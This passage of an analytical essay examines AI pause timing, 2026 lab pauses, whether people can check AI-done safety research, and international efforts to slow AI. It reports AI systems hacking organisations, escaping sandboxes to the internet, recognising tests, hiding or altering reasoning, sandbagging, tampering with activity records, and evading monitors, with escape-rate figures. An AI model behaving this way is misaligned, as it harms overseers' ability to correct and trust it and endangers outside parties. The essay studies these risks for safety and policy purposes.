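Bostrom's method has a serious weakness. It adds up years of life, so it treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97 per cent of people, provided that the survivors live for 1,400 years. Few people would accept the second option. Bostrom does consider the possibility that people value extra years less once they already expect many, which makes the best waits longer. But he leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct. In a note above the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*,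 he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that a final judgement would have to include other important factors. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

If safety research progresses very slowly, Bostrom usually recommends an early launch, whereas Barnett and Scher would recommend a longer halt. They could agree on the rate of progress and still draw opposite conclusions, because they disagree about how bad extinction would be compared with the ordinary deaths that happen during a delay. Measuring the rate would do more to settle the dispute between advocates of short and long delays, who mostly share the aim of avoiding extinction.

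### What developers did with their pauses in 2026

Several AI companies paused some of their work in 2026, so there is now some evidence of what developers do with extra time.

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July and early signs emerged that its next model, Astra, might have critically dangerous hacking abilities. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

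OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the work. Engineers isolated risky programs from the internet and from other internal networks, and removed shared services that a model might exploit. They extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which the stronger models use tools. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Staff must pause the activity if the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also applied its main alignment techniques at more stages of training.

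By 18 August, smaller training runs were going ahead. Many experiments with Astra remained paused until they met the new security standards, and the largest planned run remained paused until the company restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

The pause did not establish that Astra was safe. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote down much less of its reasoning. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway.

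The second pause began around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Over the next 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its research environments, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October and has barred internet access during frontier training.

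About three weeks later, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because its researchers had safety concerns. The company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Their concerns changed what the company did, as safety tests are meant to. But halting a release does not make the model safer or protect the company's own systems from it.

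Anthropic's first halt came after it disclosed in July that Claude had hacked three organisations during evaluations. At the end of August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a longer delay of at least six weeks, moving the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January. Amodei could extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). No particular incident caused the delay. Amodei wanted the company "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

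Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. For alignment, Anthropic is improving its training tasks and data, and checking whether major changes to its algorithms would make models less safe or harder to monitor. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research.

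### Whether the time made AI safer

The clearest result so far is better security. OpenAI's agents found real ways out of its research environments, and engineers closed them. That reduces the danger from the next model even if it is no better aligned. But patches are less durable than the knowledge in Gan's model. Fixing one flaw doesn't stop a stronger AI from finding another, as the later discoveries by METR and Redwood suggest. Strict isolation from the internet should stay useful for longer than any single patch.

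The pauses also improved some tests. OpenAI now has AI agents attack its own research environments, which tests containment much better than waiting for a model to escape by accident. But tests of a model's motives don't seem to have kept up, because Astra often recognised them. Business Standard, citing Axios's sources, reports that some unreleased models also show signs of hiding their reasoning or writing explanations that mislead the people monitoring them.

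There is much less evidence of progress in alignment. OpenAI used familiar techniques more widely, but its August announcement includes no before-and-after figures for how often its models misbehave. Anthropic's delay has just begun, so its results are not yet known.

This doesn't mean that a longer pause would fail. At Gan's fitted productivity, 11 days of safety research at the usual level would reduce later hazard by about 3 per cent, or about 8 per cent if a company devoted all its computing power to safety. Nobody could have detected either change. Six weeks would reduce hazard by between 11 and 28 per cent, which might just be detectable if Anthropic measured it. The companies also spent much of their extra time on urgent repairs, and a planned pause could leave more time for research.

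### How to measure safety productivity

Gan concludes that regulators most need to know how much safety research reduces hazard and how well the knowledge carries over to stronger models. Nobody can count catastrophes that happen at most once, so researchers would have to count something milder, such as how often a model takes a seriously harmful action that nobody authorised. A study could work like this:

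1. Outside evaluators count these actions while a model of fixed capability works on a very large number of realistic tasks.
2. The developer does a recorded amount of safety research, and the evaluators count again using tasks that neither the researchers nor the model have seen.
3. The developer applies the same methods to its next, stronger model, and the evaluators measure how much of the improvement remains.

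The main result would be how long it takes to halve the rate of harmful actions. Gan's fitted productivity implies about eight months if 5 per cent of computing power goes to safety. If it actually took more than about 14 months, no plan could meet both the ceiling and the deadline in his example. If it took around 80 months, safety productivity would be a tenth of the fitted value, and a delay of a year or two would achieve very little.

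Chen and colleagues' experiment on ten alignment failures was already a small version of the second and third steps. But those failures were fairly mild, and a model that reveals private information less often isn't necessarily less likely to escape human control.

Measuring whether rare failures have become less common also takes very large samples. According to KTVU, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs to find the three organisations that Claude had hacked. If safety research halved that rate, an equally large review should find one or two, and that drop could easily be chance. With ten times as many runs, a fall from about 30 to 15 would be much more convincing.

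A model that can detect tests could ruin the study, because its harmful actions might become rarer in tests but not elsewhere. Evaluators could reduce this problem by using records of ordinary work, which gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since the attack on Hugging Face and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions linked to its agents, ANI reports. If the company published how often such actions occurred in each generation of models and what safety work it did between generations, outsiders could make a first rough estimate of safety productivity.

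## Can people check safety research done by AI?

Extra time and labour make AI safer only if the research they produce is right. In Gan's example, safety knowledge has to halve the danger about 5.8 times to bring the final model under the limit. If AI systems reported all those halvings, but two came from a faulty method and never happened, the real danger would be four times the limit. The developer would go ahead, believing the model was safe, whereas a problem known to be unsolved would have given it a reason to wait. Automated alignment research therefore depends on whether people can tell its good results from its bad ones.

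Four researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) think safety research done by AI will be harder to check than its supporters expect. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that even AI systems with no hidden aims could produce a convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessment. They set aside the worries that AI systems will sabotage the research or fail to find a solution.

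Under one plan, each AI model helps to align the next. The work on each new model ends with an estimate of the chance that it is scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden aim. If that chance is low enough, the developer has the model help to align its successor.

### Tasks with and without a clear answer

Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if experts can verify success and reliably agree on it, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge.

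One safety task with a clear measure of success is stopping a model from claiming to have finished work it hasn't done. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples on impossible coding tasks. Suppose an AI proposes a new training method to reduce this. People can write 1,000 new impossible tasks, run the model on them before and after the training, and count the false claims. If the number falls from about 290 to 100, the method works on tasks like these, whether or not anybody understands why.

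Suppose the developer asks the same AI researcher whether the next, much stronger model will be honest about things it has a reason to hide. It writes a report that cites the fall from 290 to 100, adds a dozen similar results, and concludes that the model will be honest. Reviewers then have to judge whether false claims about coding reveal much about other kinds of dishonesty, and whether the training removed the habit or only taught the model what the tests look like. Experts could disagree about both, and no count can settle whether the report is right. The developer can't safely find out by releasing the model and waiting to see whether it does something terrible.

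Safety researchers often have to measure stand-ins for what they care about. Tasks that look well defined can also involve fuzzy judgements. For example, an AI agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test, and how to interpret what the model did.

### How errors enter and add up

None of this requires an AI system to deceive anyone. Developers train models partly by rewarding work that people approve of. This teaches a model to be right when people judge accurately, but to make mistakes they don't notice when they judge badly. The errors that remain are therefore the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

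Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make unfamiliar mistakes too. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Reviewers may also face arguments they can't follow, and so much material that they have to hurry.

Human research contains errors too, and whole fields have shared them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced them to abandon the idea. Science recovers from such mistakes because later experiments expose them. But whether people or AI did the safety research, an overconfident assessment might lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone ran the experiment that would have exposed the error. It is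 reasonable to predict that AI errors will be harder to find than human ones, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure the difference.

Errors matter more when many results share them. Copies of one model have the same training and blind spots, and their human reviewers may share blind spots too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each offer evidence that the next model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

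Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of scheming starts at 50 per cent and that each of ten papers reports results that are twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰ to 1), and the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence and the chance is still 50 per cent. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 50, or about 5 per cent, fifty times as high. A hundred more papers that relied on the same theory would not bring it below 5 per cent.

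Each paper in this example could be correct within its stated assumptions. The mistake is in how somebody combined them, so a reviewer who checked the papers one at a time would miss it.

### Carlsmith's answer

Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A reader could check a string theory textbook by working through its claims, or by looking into its authors' reputation and how it was reviewed. Most people do some of both.

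People can judge AI research mainly by its output when tests or proofs exist. If the output is harder to judge, they need to know more about the system that produced it. They can study how the system behaves in a huge range of situations and use interpretability to look for signs of what it is trying to do. Automated researchers could run many of these experiments, and since people can check this work, it would help them decide how far to trust the systems on research that is harder to check.

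Some of these experiments would put people in the position of reviewers who lack the expertise to judge the work. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. Or they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI assistance helps those people spot them.

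Bowkis and colleagues object to this step from work people can check to work they can't. Researchers might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model may learn little about it, and nobody can directly grade its new designs to find out. Dividing a hard question into easier ones, as in a debate between AI systems, also leaves some pieces that need judgement. Existing methods of this sort have no good way to recombine pieces of evidence that share assumptions.

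Carlsmith accepts part of this argument. He doubts that a large team of untrained people could judge new work in string theory, even if they divided up the work, and he regards a safety case as partly conceptual work. But he replies that automated researchers need only match the best human experts. That is a good reply for the first generation of automated researchers, but a weaker one for later generations, which Bowkis and colleagues expect to build their assessments from unfamiliar concepts and a much larger body of evidence.

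Carlsmith's answer also depends heavily on AI systems not hiding their aims. He compares the problem to reviewing an employee's code. A manager's review may catch innocent bugs but miss ones the employee has hidden, so the manager needs some other reason to trust the employee. If a model does good work on easy questions to win trust for later, its record on those questions doesn't show how it will behave on hard ones.

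He sees three ways around this. Models good enough for the job may turn out not to scheme, developers may learn to detect and prevent scheming, or they may get useful work from scheming models under strict controls. The last option scares him. He would use it only briefly, and preferably for research that people can check by experiment or proof. When he wrote the essay in spring 2025, he thought the models of that time were quite unlikely to be scheming, but those models are now several generations old.

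### What happened when experts marked AI research

Most experiments on automated research use tasks with a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions without one. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect that a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and additional money for chips. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

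They rejected both, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But within ten hours they dropped the most ambitious ideas after weak tests, often on small or artificial datasets. One agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". GPT-5.6 Sol made similar mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues gave it the second question.

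The experts, who had spent months on these questions, easily recognised the bad work. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. However, it usually recommended a "weak reject" where the experts saw a clear one, and it listed fatal flaws alongside trivial ones. A separate AI reviewing tool recommended accepting some early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that, because both papers were bad, a reviewer that automatically rejected everything would have done just as well.

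The study has other limits. It covered only two papers, the reviewers knew that AI had written them, and each reviewer had already answered the question in a different way. Some members of the core team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The team published the reviews so that others could judge. A more serious limit is that Bowkis and colleagues worry about papers that look good, and these looked terrible. The result is evidence that agents weren't yet ready for this kind of research, but it doesn't show whether the same experts would find a hidden error in a persuasive paper.

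Ordinary peer review gives little reassurance. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent a set of papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Careful expert review is better, but Kirgis and colleagues say it takes days per paper. At two days each, reviewing the 1,601 attempts in Anthropic's August experiment would have taken one person about 14 working years. Those attempts didn't need expert review because they had scores, which safety assessments lack.

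### Monitoring the systems that do the research

Reviewers who can't judge a result can still look at how the AI system reached it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The primer mentions safety research as one of the high-stakes uses. The monitor is often another AI model, which reads the system's actions, its chain of thought, or both.

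*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts to assess how this kind of oversight would change, and warned that the properties it relies on were likely to weaken. AISI then tracked those properties in its tests of unreleased models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of them were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

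*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, gives the main figures from AISI's tests. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* describes OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra, which measured how often a model could alter its written reasoning when told to.

| Property | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problems solved without written working, by the time a strong student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
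| Attempts to leave a simulated test environment that succeeded without an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2) |
| Instructions to alter written reasoning that the model followed | 1.7% (GPT-5.5 Thinking), 16.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 60.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The first row matters because a monitor can't read reasoning that a model never writes down. The second looks worse than it is, because AISI had told Claude Mythos 5.2 to try to escape, its safeguards were off, the environment was the weakest of those AISI simulated, and the monitor saw only the model's actions. The 45 per cent figure also excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions. On the measure that excludes refusals, the newest model AISI tested, which it identifies only by a code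 name, scored 32 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for Mythos. That is still more than twice the earlier level.

The last row covers fairly short reasoning, and AISI found that models still struggle to leave something out of reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words. But the change has been quick. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking managed this kind of control only 0.3 per cent of the time over longer passages, which OpenAI took as a good sign. The study behind that report found that reinforcement learning made models much worse at controlling their reasoning. But in November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning can make them better at it, as can training on text that other models wrote. The effect evidently depends on how models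 are trained, so developers may have some influence over it. OpenAI still expects models' written reasoning to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

One encouraging sign is that Astra set off roughly half as many serious warnings of misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggests that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. But if models are harder to monitor, it is also harder to establish that they are safer. If a model misbehaves 100 times and a monitor catches 80 per cent of the cases, there are 80 warnings. If the next model misbehaves just as often and the monitor catches 40 per cent, there are only 40 warnings, even though the model behaves no better. Nobody has shown that this happened with Astra, but ruling it out would require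 measuring how many cases the monitor misses as well as counting the warnings.

People can still learn a good deal from an AI's written reasoning. When AISI tested in a simulation whether Astra would attack targets outside its authorised task, Astra often wrote that the targets were out of bounds before attacking them. When OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own activity, their reasoning about it remained transparent. AISI considers monitoring most useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. Sabotaging a research project that lasts several days would probably take a lot of reasoning, but slanting one judgement in its conclusion might take very little.

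### Models that recognise tests

In one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs, 凤凰网科技 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. AISI found that models sometimes change their behaviour according to whether someone is monitoring them, though a model that wonders whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. In OpenAI's tests, Astra deliberately underperformed in some cases, although the company says this doesn't mean it routinely deceives users, according to Financial Express.

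This weakens the half of Carlsmith's answer that relies on studying model behavior much more than the half that relies on checking output directly. A mathematical proof is valid whether or not the model that wrote it knew about the test, and people can repeat an experiment without knowing the model's motives. But studies of how a model will behave on questions whose answers nobody can check assume that it acts in roughly the same way when people can check. If a model can tell which answers people will check, good answers to those questions are weaker evidence about the rest. As models get better at recognizing tests, developers will have to rely more on output they can verify directly, which they lack for an overall safety assessment.

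### A trial with known errors

The best way to find out whether people can check AI safety research would be to give them research that contains errors and count how many errors they find. Bowkis and colleagues propose a version in which one team has an AI system hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help.

A convincing trial would be blinded, unlike the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Reviewers would receive a mixture of sound and faulty safety research, some done by people and some by AI, without knowing which was which. Some reviewers would work alone and others with an AI assistant. The organisers would record false alarms as well as missed errors, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything. The trial would need several hundred errors, because with only 100 in each group, a difference between catching 80 and 90 per cent could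 easily be due to chance.

The errors should include mistakes AI systems made on their own, because planted ones may be easier to spot. Organisers could find natural mistakes by giving agents research questions that people have answered since the agents' training ended. Some errors should also be faulty conclusions in an assessment of sound papers, such as one that overlooks an assumption ten of the papers share. If reviewers caught nearly all the faulty code but missed most of the faulty conclusions, developers would have good reason to use AI for experiments but not for the final assessment.

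The trial should also measure whether reviewers miss the same errors. Three reviewers who each miss 20 per cent of errors will together miss only 0.8 per cent if their misses are independent, but still 20 per cent if they all miss the same ones.

Nobody could say for certain where the errors were in work beyond every human expert, so a test of how well people review such work would have to use a substitute. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking non-experts to judge material that specialists can check, and measuring how much their judgement improves with different kinds of help from AI. If even the best help left them far behind the specialists, people would have little reason to trust their own review of research by systems much more capable than themselves. A good result would be less conclusive, because an AI system that helps honestly when specialists know the answers might not do so when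 nobody knows them.

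## Can AI development be slowed?

A trial of that size would take months, and few developers will wait for the results if their rivals carry on. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies agreed that the industry should slow down, but their companies all kept building frontier models. Some may not have meant it, but even if they were all sincere, each company's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

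### The competitive problem

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, must each decide whether to slow down or race. The table gives invented values for the four possible outcomes, with A's value first and B's second. Each value accounts for both profit and danger.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers do best if they both slow down. A developer that slows down alone gets the worst outcome, because it loses customers, investors and researchers while the other company builds the dangerous system anyway.

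If A believes that B will slow down with probability *q*, slowing down is worth 4*q* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Slowing down is therefore better for A only if *q* is above two thirds. If each developer thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to slow down, both will race, although both would prefer that they both slowed down.

Like Carlsmith's example of two countries, this is a stag hunt, and cooperation gets harder with more players. If A has four rivals, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of slowing down, the chance that all four do so is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. That is just under the two thirds that A needs, assuming a single racer is enough to spoil the result.

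Other things being equal, an agreement would also be harder to reach once AI research is fully automated. Rodriguez points out that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. Once AI does all the work of AI research, its rivals could make several months' progress in that time. If this lowered the value of slowing down alone from 0 to −4, A would have to be 86 per cent sure that B would slow down too.

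Verification reduces how much A needs to trust B. If A can inspect B's data centres and speed up again as soon as it catches B racing, slowing down while B races sets A back only briefly. Raising the value of that outcome from 0 to 1.5 means A should slow down whenever *q* is above one third.

A binding rule can remove the need for trust. If racing carries a 3-point penalty, A should slow down whatever it expects B to do, because slowing down earns A more than racing both if B slows down (4 points rather than 0) and if B races (0 rather than −1).

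The penalty would also deter a developer who thinks the danger is imaginary and values racing alone at 5 instead of 3. Verification alone would not, because this developer would want to race even if certain that the other would slow down. Carlsmith warns that some governments and companies might not want an agreement under which everybody slows down. But a penalty deters only those who expect to be caught, so a binding rule needs verification as well.

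### How voluntary commitments have fared

Anthropic used to have a commitment to pause training that did not depend on its rivals. In the 2023 version of its safety policy, it wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

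Anthropic explained the change as a response to a "collective action problem", roughly the problem in the table. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. It uses that term roughly to mean models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

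- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

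Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind. The right-hand column of the table shows this situation, where racing is the better choice. Anthropic revised the policy again in July, and version 3.4 still includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic admitted in February that no situation of this kind had yet arisen. It gave up the pledge because it expected one to arise, and trust fails in the same way in a stag hunt. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes another reason. Under the old policy, announcing that a model had reached a dangerous level could force Anthropic to adopt expensive safeguards or pause, so the company had an incentive not to announce it.

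The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who had pushed for the change writes that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. The employee accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving a different impression.

OpenAI had made its own commitments conditional a year earlier, in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework requires adequate safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development too for a model with "Critical" capability. But OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases such a system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase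 the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Rodriguez paraphrases OpenAI's clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well," which leaves out its conditions. The clause lets OpenAI lower its standards only part of the way to a careless rival's. But another company with a similar clause can then set its standards a little below OpenAI's, and standards could fall step by step without any company breaking a promise. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

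OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company was rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared Astra the company's first Critical model and linked to the announcement of the 2025 version of the framework.

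In a stag hunt, where each company does best if they all slow down, a company's credible promise to slow down if its rivals do has some value because it gives them a reason to slow down too. But Anthropic and OpenAI would each have to check whether their competitors were slowing down, and neither can inspect the other's data centres.

Companies do sometimes accept delays when no binding rule requires them. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety cases and alignment requirements "slow the pace of model releases", though it did not say by how much. OpenAI and Anthropic had also paused some of their work for days or weeks. But a company can delay for that long without falling behind its competitors, so these cases are weak evidence of whether it would accept a delay that made it lose the lead.

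### What governments have done

No government had set a binding limit on the pace of frontier development by early December 2026. The United States could do the most to slow it, because the leading companies are American, but President Trump has repeatedly refused to do so. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary and carries no penalty for a company that races ahead, though its independent audits may provide some verification.

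Some laws already bind developers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. These laws deal with transparency and risk management, and neither limits the pace of AI development.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The two countries had also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times,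 2026).

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. China's state news agency reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both accounts and says the United States will restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

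These measures could prevent a misunderstanding from turning into a war, but they don't limit how fast either country develops AI. Shared testing methods might eventually help with verification, since two governments can't enforce a safety standard if they measure safety differently. The next meeting between Trump and Xi was due in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

In late September several heads of state issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which proposed an international institution to govern AI. The call is not binding, but it may make a later agreement easier. Brakel (2026), who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the proposal in *We must pressure AI companies*. Brakel also wanted countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement at once, and to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between China and the United States.

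Burnham wants a G20 agreement in 2027 based on principles that include transparency and independent verification of AI development, The Straits Times reports. G20 leaders will not meet until November of that year, and he acknowledges that the world can't wait that long to act.

### Chips are easier to control than ideas

An agreement to slow AI development would do little if nobody could tell who was breaking it. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute, and GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* gives several reasons why governments can control it. Large projects often need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity, so they are hard to hide. Inspectors can count the chips and work out how much computing they can do. Governments can also stop someone from getting chips, whereas data, algorithms and models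 are much harder to withhold.

The chip supply chain would also make a slowdown easier to enforce. The most advanced chips come from a few factories, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Governments could therefore control most new advanced chips by regulating a few companies, although they would still have to find the chips already in use.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have designed an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous AI research. People would keep access to current, safe applications. Verification is central to the agreement because the two countries don't trust each other.

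The restrictions on research are there because improving algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed cap on compute becomes weaker over time. Rodriguez compares such a cap to a limit on how much fuel a car may use, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly after using a fraction of the compute.

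To illustrate with invented figures, suppose governments cap training runs at 90,000 chips, just enough for today's best model, and efficiency triples each year.

1. After one year, the same model takes 30,000 chips.
2. After two years it takes 10,000, a ninth of the original number.
3. A company that stays at the cap for those two years can train a model that would have taken 810,000 chips at the start.

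To hold capabilities where they were, governments would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year, until it fell below what inspectors can detect. If inspectors miss anything smaller than 5,000 chips, someone could secretly train today's best model after about 2.6 years. If inspectors could find clusters of 500 chips, that would take about 4.7 years. The tenfold improvement in detection adds only about 2.1 years because efficiency grows tenfold in that time.

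On these numbers, the delay of a year or two that Amodei wants could rely mainly on counting chips. The halt that Barnett and Scher propose might last for decades, so it would also have to slow algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency took two years to triple instead of one, each of these periods would double.

Algorithmic progress is hard to slow because a researcher with a good idea is much harder to notice than a data centre. Carlsmith considers this progress a serious limit on how long restraint can last, since any compute outside the rules becomes more powerful as algorithms improve. He adds that this assumes the people using that compute have access to the best algorithms. A secret project wouldn't benefit from methods it couldn't obtain, so better security at the leading companies would help a compute cap last longer.

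Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* therefore recommends a hard cap on the total compute that companies use internally for research and development. The AI Futures Project thinks that outside auditors with extensive access to the companies could check how each one divides its compute. The cap would slow both the discovery and the use of better methods, but it would do little to slow work on ideas that researchers can test on a few chips.

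Governments could also define the limit by time. The 2015 nuclear agreement was designed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other countries could react if it broke the rules. Governments could similarly set an AI cap so that a violator would need, say, two years to build a dangerous model, and lower the cap whenever better algorithms shortened that time. This would be harder to apply to AI, because nobody can predict AI progress as reliably as uranium enrichment.

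### How far behind rivals are

A country or company can safely slow down alone only for as long as its lead lasts, and estimates of these leads are rough. The AI Futures Project estimated that China would need about a year to catch up. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be six to eight months behind the best closed ones.

These figures measure different things. A developer that is eight months behind would reach the leader's current level in eight months if it advanced as fast as the leader had. With fewer chips, it might advance at two thirds of that speed and need a year. It might also slow down as it got closer, if much of its progress came from training on the leader's outputs.

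Estimates of the lead over China can be wrong in either direction. Companies often keep their strongest models private for a while, so comparing released models can underestimate the lead. Stealing a model could eliminate most of it at once. China could plausibly be six months or two years behind.

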